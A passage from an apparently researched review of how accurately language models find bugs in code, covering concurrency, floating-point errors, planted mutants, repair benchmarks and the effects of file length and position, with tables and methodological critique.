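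Conventional tools also raise false alarms. Intel Inspector reported races in 45% of the race-free programs in Chen and colleagues' set. In another test, a language model that analyzed code in several stages had a higher F1 score than established tools such as ThreadSanitizer, OpenRace and SVF. The test covered more than 3,950 concurrent files, with about 1.4 million lines from benchmarks, Linux-kernel verification tasks and real projects. The model's detection rate was about the same as the tools', so its higher score came from better precision. It also did not need to compile or run the code. The model and the tools raised false alarms on different code patterns, which is a reason to use both.

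### When the processor reorders memory operations

So far each thread's operations have taken effect in the order the programmer wrote them. Real processors relax this to run faster. Suppose `x` and `y` both start at 0 and two threads run these lines:

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| `x = 1;` | `y = 1;` |
| `r1 = y;` | `r2 = x;` |

If each thread's reads and writes take effect in the written order, at least one thread must read a 1, because whichever thread reads last does so after both writes. Under total store order, a thread's read can take effect before its own earlier write to a different variable, so both threads can read 0. Partial store order also lets a thread's writes take effect out of order.

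Jain and Purandare's 2025 study includes 25 litmus tests, which are small programs designed to expose this kind of reordering. Each contains an assertion, a condition the programmer expects always to hold. None of the assertions can fail when operations take effect in the written order. Asked whether they could fail under the two relaxed memory models, GPT-4 correctly identified all 14 that could, but it also predicted failures for 7 of the 11 that could not. In the later version, every model struggled with these tests, including o1, which did best but still made mistakes.

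The litmus tests are only 38 to 74 lines long, so program length is unlikely to be the main problem. Models seem to have trouble working out which reorderings the rules allow.

### Atomicity violations in longer programs

Program length matters more in a study of atomicity violations, which occur when another task interrupts a sequence of operations that the programmer expected to run without a break. In *Automated detection of atomicity violations in large-scale systems*, He, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for them in embedded software, where a hardware event can suspend the main program and run a short routine called an interrupt handler. In one example, the main program adds 1 to a clock's seconds while a handler sets the seconds to 1. If the handler interrupts just after the main program reads 30, the handler writes 1, and the main program then resumes and overwrites it with 31.

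The researchers compared two ways of using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The baseline, a prompt adapted from earlier work on data races, showed the model some solved examples and then the whole program. Their own system, Clover, first uses static analysis to find variables at risk, cuts the program down to the functions that involve them, and labels each read and write. The model then looks for violations in that shorter code, and a second round of prompts checks its reports. The table gives detection rates, including those for Clover without the extraction step:

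| Programs | Average lines | Average shared variables | Baseline | Clover | Clover without extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP | 29 | 1.4 | 67.5% | 92.2% | 67.5% |
| RaceBench | 57 | 2.0 | 78.6% | 92.9% | 57.1% |
| Real embedded programs | 565 | 20.8 | 16.3% | 78.6% | 13.2% |

The baseline missed 183 of the 356 violations that at least one of the tested methods found, even though He and colleagues scored it more leniently, accepting answers that named only some of the operations involved.

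The drop from about 70% to 16% is much larger than the drop for races in Bayer and colleagues' averages, but the real programs also have at least ten times as many shared variables, and some were too long for the baseline to process. Among the real programs, detection does not fall steadily with length. The baseline found 6 of 34 violations in a group averaging about 190 lines per program, and 13 of 46 in a group averaging about 660.

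The last two columns are more informative because the bugs and the model are the same in both. On the real programs, extraction raised detection from 13% to 79%. This is strong evidence that the model could recognise most of these violations once it was given the relevant code. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because extraction also identifies which variables to examine and which operations read or write them. In one real program, the baseline confused `RT4_X0` with `RT4_Buffer0` and found none of the violations. Clover's labels help to prevent this mistake.

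Changing the model made less difference than removing the extraction step. Across all three groups, Clover detected 87% of the violations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91% with o1 and 77% with DeepSeek-R1. Clover's detection rate was still lower on the real programs than on the short ones, so extraction did not remove the difficulty entirely.

### Floating-point errors with known inputs

Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, tested 17 models on 90 short C functions of 10 to 30 lines. Their benchmark, InterFLOPBench, covers six types of error:

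| Error | What happens | Example | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | A nonzero number is divided by zero | `1.0 / 0.0` | 70 |
| NaN ("not a number") | An operation has no valid numerical result | `sqrt(-1.0)` | 55 |
| Overflow | The result is too large for the format | `exp(1000)` | 152 |
| Underflow | The result is too close to zero for full precision | `1e-200 * 1e-120` | 93 |
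| Cancellation | Subtracting nearly equal numbers loses accuracy | `1 - cos(x)` for tiny x | 208 |
| Comparison | The code tests two floating-point numbers for equality | `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3`, which is false | 249 |

The benchmark runs these functions on different inputs to make 1,130 samples, of which 480 have no error. The 17 models' average F1 score was 0.83 for division by zero, 0.65 for underflow and 0.61 for cancellation. Cancellation occurs three times as often as division by zero, so rarity cannot explain this order.

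The averages include small and old models, such as Mistral 7B from 2023. Recent models did much better, and GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 27B scored above 0.90 overall. Models with extended reasoning had their largest advantage on underflow and cancellation, which require following the size of a number through several steps. They also wrote 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per sample, compared with 500 to 1,000 for models without extended reasoning.

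Models remained weak at detecting overflow in the middle of a calculation. For example, `sqrt(x*x + y*y)` with x = 10²⁰⁰ and y = 0 should return 10²⁰⁰, which fits in double precision, but `x*x` overflows. Taldir and colleagues found that models tended to check whether the final answer would fit and to overlook the intermediate steps.

These scores are higher than the models would get in code review, because the prompt includes the inputs that trigger the errors. For example, one function computes log(cos(x) − y). When x = 0, setting y to −0.5 gives log(1.5), which is valid, but setting y to 1.5 gives log(−0.5), which returns NaN. The prompt includes both pairs of values without their labels, and the model has to work out the result for each. A reviewer normally sees only the function and has to think of an input that would break it, then decide whether the program could ever receive that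 input.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models could find inputs that cause large floating-point errors in 21 functions from mathematical libraries. The model proposed values, a program measured the resulting error, and the model used the best result so far to propose more, for up to an hour. Models matched or beat FPGen, a dedicated search tool, on about half of the functions. They did worse on simple calculations such as sums and dot products than on some more complicated ones. This task is also easier than code review in one respect, because the model gets a measured error after each attempt.

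The wording of the prompt had a large effect on InterFLOPBench scores as well. Taldir and colleagues tried three versions on two models:

| Prompt | Qwen3 32B, F1 | Gemma 3 27B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the six error types | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Names and definitions | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Names, definitions and a request to explain each answer | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Definitions helped Qwen3 the most. Some of that gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's rules rather than from better arithmetic. For instance, the benchmark counts any equality test between floating-point numbers as an error, a rule that a model may not apply without being given the definition. The definitions also led Gemma to report too many comparison errors, and asking it to explain its answers reduced this over-reporting. Gemma has no extended reasoning, so the explanation may have been the only place it could work through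 the calculation. The researchers used the third prompt for the main results.

### Disagreements about the correct answer

Even on functions this short, the correct label is sometimes unclear. Taldir and colleagues took their labels from FPChecker, which monitors floating-point operations as a program runs. GPT-OSS 120B's answer differed from FPChecker's label on 86 of the 1,130 samples. The researchers inspected these 86 and found that the model's answer was correct in 28.

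FPChecker checked `==` but not `!=`, which is just as unsafe. It also did not check inside library functions such as `log`, and it could not detect cancellation when the compiler merged a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. The researchers changed the code and the compiler settings so that FPChecker would catch these errors, and scored all the models against the corrected labels. The corrected labels may slightly favour GPT-OSS 120B, because the researchers used its disagreements with FPChecker to look for wrong labels and so were less likely to find mistakes that the two shared.

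FPChecker and a second tool, Herbgrind, still disagree on two kinds of cases in the benchmark. FPChecker counts a cancellation as an error even when Herbgrind finds no damage to the final result. It also reports no error in some cases where rounding has gradually destroyed 26 or more bits of accuracy, as can happen with log(1 + x). In both situations, the models' answers tended to match Herbgrind's and were scored as wrong. The low average for cancellation may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what counts as an error.

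### A NaN planted in a 60,000-token program

Taldir and colleagues also planted a bug in LULESH, a physics simulation for high-performance computers. The prompt, including the complete source file, came to about 60,000 tokens. They tried three versions of the bug, each of which divides zero by zero and so produces NaN:

| Planted expression | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
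|---|---|---|---|
| (a − a) / (a − a) | NaN | NaN | NaN |
| (a + b) / (c + d), with constants that cancel | NaN | NaN | NaN |
| (a + b) / (c + d), with computed values that cancel | Division by zero | NaN | NaN |

In its one wrong answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash found the faulty expression but mislabeled it, because it detected that the denominator was zero and missed that the numerator was zero too.

The results show that a model can find a conspicuous error even when a large amount of code surrounds it. The first expression has no sensible purpose in a physics program, so a model can recognise it without calculating anything. The third is a better test because the model has to trace where the values come from, and both newer models passed it. But all three versions produce NaN on every input, whereas most of the errors in InterFLOPBench appear only for certain values. The LULESH test therefore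 provides little evidence about whether a model would find a cancellation in a file of that size without being told which inputs to try.

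## Syntax, off-by-one and operator errors planted in correct programs

Researchers who plant a bug, as Taldir and colleagues did in LULESH, can choose its type and the line it goes on. Much of the evidence on small mistakes, such as a wrong operator or a loop that stops one step early, comes from tests built this way.

### How researchers plant a bug

In a planted-bug test, researchers make one edit of a known type to a correct program and check that it changes what the program does. In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) did this with 11 programs of 38 to 211 lines that control industrial machinery. They listed the places where a single change could pass for a programmer's mistake and made one substitution at each place they chose, such as `>` for `>=` or `AND` for `OR`. A rule for making such an edit is called a mutation operator, and the edited program is called a mutant. They compiled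 every mutant, discarded any that failed, and looked for edits that had no effect.

The last step matters because some edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged. This code finds the largest number in a list of whole numbers:

```python
best = values[0]
for v in values:
    if v > best:
        best = v
```

Changing `>` to `>=` only makes the program replace `best` with an equal number, so the edited program is an equivalent mutant, returning the same result for every list. A model that calls it correct is right, but a careless evaluation would count that answer as a missed bug. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants in real-world development are equivalent. No procedure can identify all of them, so Kabir and colleagues had two reviewers check the suspicious mutants and a fifth of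 the others. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) automatically keeps a planted bug only if the program then fails its tests. This guarantees that the bug changes the program's behaviour but excludes any bug the tests cannot catch.

When researchers plant a bug in a correct program, they know exactly where it is. They can also plant the same bug in several programs and measure false alarms on the unedited versions.

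Tests with planted bugs cannot measure how often models find the bugs that programmers really make, because a planted bug may be more conspicuous. In a pilot for *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, frontier models scored at least 90% on simple operator edits, so the researchers had language models write more plausible bugs instead. The results then depended on which model wrote the bugs. On average, models fixed 83% of those written by GPT-5.1-Codex and 68% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

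The researchers also asked experienced Python programmers to tell the planted bugs from "naturally occurring" ones, which came from DebugBench, an older benchmark whose bugs are also synthetic. The programmers were right only 55% of the time, but since both sets of bugs were synthetic, this is weak evidence of how natural the planted bugs look.

### An off-by-one error that shows at one input

Suppose a shop charges 5 per item, or 4 per item on orders of ten or more. This function contains an off-by-one error:

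```python
def price(quantity):
    if quantity > 10:
        return quantity * 4
    return quantity * 5
```

The condition should be `quantity >= 10`. For an order of exactly 10, the faulty version checks whether 10 is greater than 10, finds that it is not, and charges the full price:

| Quantity | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 11 | 44 | 44 |
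| 50 | 200 | 200 |

The two versions give the same result for every whole number except 10. A programmer who tests quantities of 3 and 50 runs both branches of the function and gets two right answers. Random tests will probably miss the error too. If 20 tests each pick a quantity from 1 to 100 at random, the chance that at least one picks 10 is only about 18%.

A model has to know the shop's rule to find this bug, because `>` would be correct if the discount applied only to orders of more than ten. Other off-by-one errors are visible in the code. In C, a loop that runs while `i <= length` and reads `values[i]` goes past the end of an array of that length, whatever the function is for. Two off-by-one errors can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, depending on whether the prompt explains what the program should do.

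### Nine planted bugs, 964 students and two early models

*Decoding Logic Errors* (MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of models with people, used bugs of this size. The study took three short C functions, each with one loop over an array, and made three faulty versions of each: one with a wrong operator, one with a wrong expression, and one that read outside the array. It asked 964 students in a first-year programming course to describe any errors, and asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 30 times per version to list all errors.

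The table gives the share of answers that identified the planted bug. For the correct versions, it gives the share that reported no bug.

| Function | Who answered | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 | Correct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest value | Students | 28% | 38% | 46% | 92% |
| | GPT-3 | 100% | 85% | 27% | 100% |
| | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 63% |
| Count the zeros | Students | 28% | 35% | 39% | 97% |
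| | GPT-3 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Average the negative values | Students | 35% | 32% | 30% | 89% |
| | GPT-3 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 41% |
| | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 both found bug 1, the operator error, every time. The paper's text and figure are inconsistent about whether bug 2 or bug 3 is the out-of-bounds error. The figure labels it bug 3. If that is right, GPT-3 was worst at finding out-of-bounds errors, detecting 66% of them across the three functions. GPT-4 missed almost no bugs of any type.

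But GPT-4 also reported problems in the correct functions, passing them in only 19 of 90 answers, a false-alarm rate of 79%. (The paper's text gives a pass rate of 42%, which does not match its table.) The problems it reported in the correct zero-counting function included a lack of comments. On the faulty versions, MacNeil and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the planted bug, no matter how many other problems it listed, which favours answers that list many problems.

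The students had the opposite tendency, finding about 35% of the bugs and passing about 93% of the correct functions. The 93% includes blank answers, which the researchers counted as "no bug". Without the blanks, the students passed 60% to 90% of the correct versions, depending on the function.

### Beginner errors and a spiral that all the models missed

*Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (Mhatre, Nader and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 on a wider range of C++ and Python code, some from teaching material and some from real projects. The researchers graded each answer on a five-step scale from no detection to complete detection.

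All three models identified the mistakes in seven beginner C++ programs, although ChatGPT only partly explained a buffer overflow. The mistakes included freeing the same memory twice and passing a copy of a variable to a function meant to change the original. In teaching examples of security flaws, the models usually found the main problem but sometimes missed a second one. Llama 4 detected that a program started a command shell unsafely but missed a file left open. Results were more mixed on bugs from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and from the Python libraries NumPy and Pandas.

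All three models got the lowest grade on a program with an off-by-one error. It was supposed to fill a square grid with numbers in a spiral, which for a 3 × 3 grid looks like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 |

The program's indexing and loop limits were wrong. Finding the mistake requires following the row and column limits as the spiral closes in, whereas a double release of memory shows up as two similar lines. This suggests that how much tracing a bug requires matters more than how elementary it is. But this is only one program, and Mhatre and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. When a model failed on the harder bugs, they also gave it hints, such as the name of the faulty function or a test that exposed the problem, so not all the grades measure unaided detection.

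Mhatre and colleagues conclude that models excel at syntactic issues in short code, but none of the seven beginner programs they describe has a plain syntax error, such as a missing bracket. Planted-bug tests tend to exclude syntax errors too. Kabir and colleagues discarded mutants that did not compile, and *Precise Debugging Benchmark* avoids deleting lines where that would break Python's indentation. Models are little needed for finding syntax errors, because compilers and interpreters report them automatically. These tests therefore give no detection rate for syntax errors to compare with the rates for boundary and logic errors, although experiments that hide syntax errors in long files do measure one.

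### Judging a changed comparison operator

Shu and colleagues removed the need to search for the bug by showing models both the original function and the mutant and asking whether the two behave the same. They used 1,650 pairs of Java functions and 544 pairs of C functions for testing. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on pairs in which the edit changed a comparison operator, such as `<` to `<=`:

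| Method | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 78% | 47% |
| Prompt with three examples | 76% | 75% |
| Model trained on similar pairs | 91% | 84% |

These accuracy figures depend on the share of equivalent pairs in the test set. Across all types of edit, 85% of the Java pairs behave differently and 83% of the C pairs are equivalent, so a model could be right about that often by always answering "different" for Java and "equivalent" for C.

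Averaging the scores for equivalent and different pairs removes that effect, and guessing again scores 50%. Given both versions of each program but no examples, a 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 54% in Java and 51% in C across all types of edit. The best of the trained models, which learned from pairs in both languages, averaged 84% in Java and 95% in C.

The prompted models were all old or small, and the prompt told them to answer only "yes" or "no", which left them no room to work through the code. Current models with extended reasoning would probably do better. In a related task, Kabir and colleagues had newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) write tests for the 11 control programs and then predict which mutants would fail them. The predictions were 86% to 94% accurate. However, all the mutants were supposed to change behaviour, so a model that always predicted failure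 could also have scored well.

Shu and colleagues sorted 129 wrong verdicts by cause:

| Cause | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Side effects of operators such as `++` and `--`, or other language rules | 37 |
| New comparison accepts some of the same values as the old one | 33 |
| Model ignored a fact established earlier in the function | 32 |
| Model missed that two calculations give the same result | 19 |
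| New comparison is the exact opposite of the old one | 4 |
| New comparison points the other way, as in `>=` and `<=` | 4 |

Partly overlapping comparisons caused far more errors than reversed ones, although that may be because the test set has more of them. In one example from aircraft collision-avoidance code, the original checks that the vertical separation between two aircraft is at least a minimum (`>=`), and the mutant checks that it equals the minimum (`==`). If the minimum is 300, both versions accept 300 and reject 200, but only the original accepts 600. The model called them equivalent, and the researchers suggest that it relied on how similar the two lines looked.

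Because of the third cause, a model may have to read the whole function to judge even a one-character edit. In a loop whose counter starts at 0 and rises by 1, `i < n` and `i != n` stop the loop at the same point as long as `n` is not negative. If the counter rises by 2 and `n` is odd, `i != n` steps over the limit and the loop continues. Whether `i != n` is a bug therefore depends on code that may be elsewhere in the function.

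### Repairing planted bugs as programs get longer

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* compares results across programs of different lengths, but it measures repair. Each program in its main set has one to four planted one-line bugs. The model receives the program with a description of its purpose and an instruction to change as little as possible. The benchmark has three measures:

- The test-pass rate is the share of repaired programs that pass all their tests.
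- Repair recall is the share of planted bugs that the model fixes. To check one fix, the researchers combine it with known correct fixes for the other bugs and run the tests.
- Edit precision is the share of the model's edited lines that were needed for a successful fix, with a small allowance for longer fixes.

If a program has two one-line bugs and a model changes ten lines, but only one of those changes fixes a bug, the model's repair recall is 50% and its edit precision is 10%.

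| Model | Edit precision | Repair recall | Test-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 56.6% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Grok Code Fast | 54.6% | 66.5% | 58.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 51.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.4% | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
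| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

The scores cover the 5,751 programs left after the researchers removed 1,838 that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. On the full set, repair recall ranges from 73% to 88%.

Repair recall is an imperfect measure of detection. It can be too low because a model may find the faulty line but write a bad fix. It can also be too high, because the models were told that each program needed debugging, and a model that rewrites most of a program can remove a bug without identifying it. The low edit precision of GPT-5.1-Codex suggests that it often did this. Heavy rewriting also explains how its recall can be lower than its test-pass rate, since the scoring method cannot always match a rewritten section to the bug it fixed. Because every program in the set has a bug, there is no false-alarm rate. Edit precision is only a rough substitute,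 since it measures how much unnecessary editing a model does while fixing a real bug.

The researchers also compared five of the models across bug categories. Four were best at fixing faulty library calls and conflicts between library versions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well in every category. The researchers suggest that such library errors are common in training data. Off-by-one errors are part of a broader category of faulty checks, so the results don't include a separate rate for them.

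Averaged over the nine models, all three measures fall as the buggy program gets longer. The paper shows this in a chart without exact figures. It argues that longer programs lead models to make more unnecessary edits, because if the bugs were just harder to fix, recall and test-pass rate would fall while precision stayed the same. But the benchmark counts the lines in a failed fix as unneeded, so precision would also fall if the bugs were harder to fix. For example, a model that changes only the four faulty lines but gets two of them wrong has an edit precision of 50%.

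The number of bugs may also explain part of the decline. The planted bugs must be at least three lines apart, so a program with four of them cannot be very short, and a model has to fix all four to pass the tests. This affects repair recall less because it counts each bug separately. The decline in repair recall is therefore better evidence that bugs in longer programs are harder to fix, though the longer programs may also perform more difficult tasks.

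A second set, with 484 programs, has bugs that span several lines. Nearly half of these programs are files of 110 to 1,222 lines from real projects. Three models took both tests:

| Model | Repair recall, full one-line set | Repair recall, multi-line set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 77.8% | 59.1% |

The drop of 8 to 19 points combines the effects of longer programs and longer bugs, and a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the bugs in the project files. Five newer models took only the multi-line test. Three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro (85.6%), Claude Opus 4.7 (83.4%) and GPT-5.5 (83.0%), had higher repair recall than the models in the table. The other two, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6, reached 62.7% and 62.3%.

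## Experiments that lengthen the code around a bug

Other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of length by adding code around one type of bug or moving the bug within the file.

### Syntax errors in files of up to 16,000 tokens

In *Bug in the Code Stack*, Lee, Sharma and Hu (2024) made long Python files by stacking short, unrelated code samples. Each file was 500 to 16,000 tokens long and contained one syntax error, such as a missing colon or a mismatched bracket. They placed the error at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and asked 11 models for its line number and type.

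The samples were unrelated, so the extra code added length but no information about the bug. The prompt numbered the lines and listed the seven possible error types. The table shows the share of errors for which a model correctly identified both the line and the type. The last row excludes Llama 3 70B, which could not accept the longest files.

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
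| GPT-4o | 82% | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 78% | 70% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 79% | 61% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 67% | 23% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 50% | 43% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 43% | 13% | 6% |
| Average of ten models | 65% | 53% | 34% | 29% |

Four of the models in the table scored between 82% and 86% on the shortest files but between 18% and 74% at 16,000 tokens, a difference that a test on short code would not have revealed. GPT-4o's 8-point drop could be chance. The paper describes 25 runs per model at each length, but some of its rates, such as 91%, are impossible with 25 runs.

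Averaged over all models and lengths, accuracy was 65% for missing colons, 61% for missing parentheses, 32% for mismatched brackets and 26% for missing quotation marks. The last figure may be misleadingly low, because the models may often have found the right line but called a missing mark "mismatched", which counted as a failure. GPT-4o correctly identified 91% of mismatched quotation marks but only 18% of missing ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 92% and 5%. The experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate, since every file had an error and the models were told this in the prompt.

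No one appears to have published a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-4o lost little accuracy by 16,000 tokens and two newer Gemini models identified every version of the bug planted in LULESH at about 60,000 tokens.

### Web vulnerabilities near the end of a file

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, studied three security flaws common in web applications. One was SQL injection, the flaw in the database query shown earlier. The others were:

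- **Cross-site scripting (XSS):** a site puts a user's text into a page without making it harmless, so an attacker's script can run in another visitor's browser.
- **Path traversal:** a user supplies a file name such as `../../secrets.txt`, which leads outside the folder the program meant to open.

Researchers collected 794 real files, each with a path traversal, SQL injection or cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw, along with the repaired versions, and tested six models from 2023 and 2024. The prompt named the flaw to look for and asked the model to quote a faulty line. A detection counted only if the repair had changed the quoted line. GPT-4o detected 57% of the path traversals, 51% of the SQL injections and 31% of the XSS flaws.

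Its published scores imply that it also reported a flaw in 94% to 99% of the repaired files, depending on the type. Because it almost always answered yes, most of its misses probably came from naming the wrong line rather than from calling the file safe.

For all three flaw types, detection was lower in larger files and for flaws further from the start. XSS had the steepest decline. But a flaw 20,000 characters into a file can only occur in a long file, so the effects of file size and position are hard to separate in real files.

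The researchers therefore took five examples of each type from the same flaws, put the faulty code into a block of about 500 characters, and inserted it at every 500-character step in files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters. They filled the rest of each file with other functions from the same project. File size and the flaw's position both still affected detection, and position had the stronger effect. In the largest files, the models mostly found flaws near the beginning and missed those near the end, a pattern the researchers call "lost in the end".

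Even 25,000 characters is only about 7,000 tokens, a small fraction of the 128,000 that GPT-4o accepts. However, the 530 test files per flaw reuse the same five examples, so they provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. The statistical tests treat the files as separate observations, which probably overstates the certainty of the results.

The better-known pattern in long texts is "lost in the middle", in which models use information at the start and end more reliably than information in between. Lee and colleagues found roughly that pattern with syntax errors. The tasks may explain the difference. A file with one syntax error usually has nothing else that looks like one, whereas a web application may have dozens of lines that handle user input, most of them safe. A model that has to quote one line may pick an early candidate, and the wrong answers in the 16,000- and 25,000-character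 files did cluster near the start. Sovrano and colleagues offer another explanation. Most of the real flaws they collected were in the first 10,000 characters of their files, so models may have learned from similar code to look there.

### The same code in a different order

Order also matters when the model has a failing test. Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Order Matters!*, gave GPT-4o mini a failing test and a list of the methods (named blocks of code) that the test had run, and asked it to rank the most suspicious ones. Across 501 real Java bugs, it ranked the faulty method first 57% of the time when that method was at the top of the list, and 19% of the time when the same list was reversed.

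The gap was almost as large in the shortest quarter of the prompts, which averaged six methods, at 79% against 44%. Order therefore mattered even when the faulty method was not thousands of tokens away. Part of the gap may come from the model keeping the order it received, since copying the list would score 100% in one arrangement and close to zero in the other. Memorised bugs are unlikely to explain the gap, because it was still about 20 points after the researchers renamed the methods and limited each prompt to 50 of them.

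Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, planted one-line bugs in 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the faulty line. Of the bugs the models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. This comparison isolates the effect of position less well because the bugs also differ in other ways. For example, a misplaced `return` disables more of the program when it comes early, which may make it easier to notice.

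The researchers also reordered the functions in the Java programs, and the models then failed on 83% of the bugs they had previously located. The average failure rate was 84% after a single harmless edit of any kind, such as a renamed variable or a misleading comment. Reordering was therefore no more disruptive than edits that left the code in place, so the result is not strong evidence that position matters. Some of these failures may also be ordinary variation between runs, because the starting set contained only bugs that the model had located once.

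### What splitting a file recovers and what it costs

If models overlook the end of a long file, showing them less at a time may help. Sovrano and colleagues split their vulnerable files into chunks of up to 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters and asked about each chunk separately. The table gives the detection rate for whole files, then the best rate with chunks and the chunk size in brackets.

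| Model | Path traversal | SQL injection | XSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% → 67% (6,500) | 51% → 65% (1,500) | 31% → 41% (500) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60% → 66% (6,500) | 47% → 63% (500) | 24% → 40% (500) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% → 53% (1,500) | 47% → 64% (500) | 19% → 38% (500) |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% → 50% (1,500) | 48% → 55% (1,500) | 23% → 28% (1,500) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 48% → 55% (3,000) | 43% → 66% (500) | 24% → 43% (500) |

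The paper reports an average improvement of over 37% relative to the original rates. The average gain over all six models is about 12 percentage points.

Some of that gain comes from giving the models more guesses. A typical XSS file has about 8,700 characters, so it splits into about 18 chunks of 500 characters, and a model can name up to 18 lines instead of one. GPT-4o's accuracy on those chunks was 38%, so it must have flagged at least 62% of the chunks that contained no flaw. The researchers also chose the best of four chunk sizes after seeing the results, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

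Rafi and colleagues tested a form of splitting that avoids the extra guesses. They showed the model part of the list at a time and had it update a single ranking. The table gives the share of Java bugs for which it ranked the faulty method first:

| Methods per prompt | Faulty method at start of list | Faulty method at end | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 57% | 19% | 38% |
| 50 | 55% | 34% | 45% |
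| 30 | 52% | 35% | 44% |
| 10 | 43% | 42% | 43% |

Groups of ten methods almost removed the effect of order. But going from 50 methods to ten did not improve the average, because methods at the start of the list lost about as much as those at the end gained.

Splitting can also separate a line from the code that makes it safe. Suppose a PHP file contains these two lines, far apart:

```php
$name = $db->real_escape_string($_GET['name']);

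$query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" . $name . "'";
```

The first line makes the user's text safe to put in the query. A model given only the second line will probably report SQL injection, because its input doesn't include that safeguard. Sovrano and colleagues found that this kind of missing context caused most of the false alarms from chunking. Missing context can also hide bugs. If one chunk releases a block of memory and another writes to it, neither chunk contains the whole bug.

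The need for context may explain why the two GPT-4 models did best on path traversal with the largest chunks. *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification* (2026) argues for giving models whole files for the same reason. Extra length may even help within single functions. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that F1 scores for vulnerability detection rose with function length, though F1 would also rise if a larger share of the longer functions were vulnerable.

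Clover, the system for finding atomicity violations, partly avoids this problem by selecting the functions that involve a shared variable instead of cutting the file at fixed intervals. This method requires identifying which variables to follow, so it does not transfer directly to every kind of bug.

### Checking one line at a time

In *If LLMs Would Just Look*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) directed a model to each line in turn, working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on code that always contained a vulnerability. With ordinary prompts, the model's accuracy fell quickly as the code got longer. The line it ranked most suspicious was vulnerable less than 10% of the time in C code of more than 80 lines, and less than 5% of the time in code of more than 300 lines across all their datasets. *Where's the Bug?* (2025) likewise found that several methods of locating bugs did little better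 than chance on fragments of 60 lines or more.

Their system, LOVA, uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that control how much each token influences the processing of later ones. It works in four steps:

1. Number the lines, give the model the code, and record the attention weights.
2. Repeat this once for every line, each time adding an instruction to pay attention to that line.
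3. Calculate how much each instruction changed the weights.
4. Pass those changes to a second, smaller neural network, trained on known vulnerabilities, which scores every line.

In the table, the detection rate is the share of vulnerable lines that the method marks.

| Code | Method | Detection rate | Precision | Top-ranked line is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C functions, average 60 lines | Ordinary prompt | 43.4% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
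| | LOVA | 13.2% | 37.6% | 24.5% |
| C files, average 230 lines | Ordinary prompt | 45.1% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| | LOVA | 10.5% | 29.9% | 35.8% |

LOVA improved the accuracy of the top-ranked line far more in files than in functions, but it marked a much smaller share of the vulnerable lines. The ordinary prompt's higher detection rate is weak evidence that the model could locate bugs, because the model marked so many lines. The functions had about four vulnerable lines each and the files about five, so marking lines at random would have given a precision of roughly 7% in functions and 2% in files, almost the same as the model's with that prompt.

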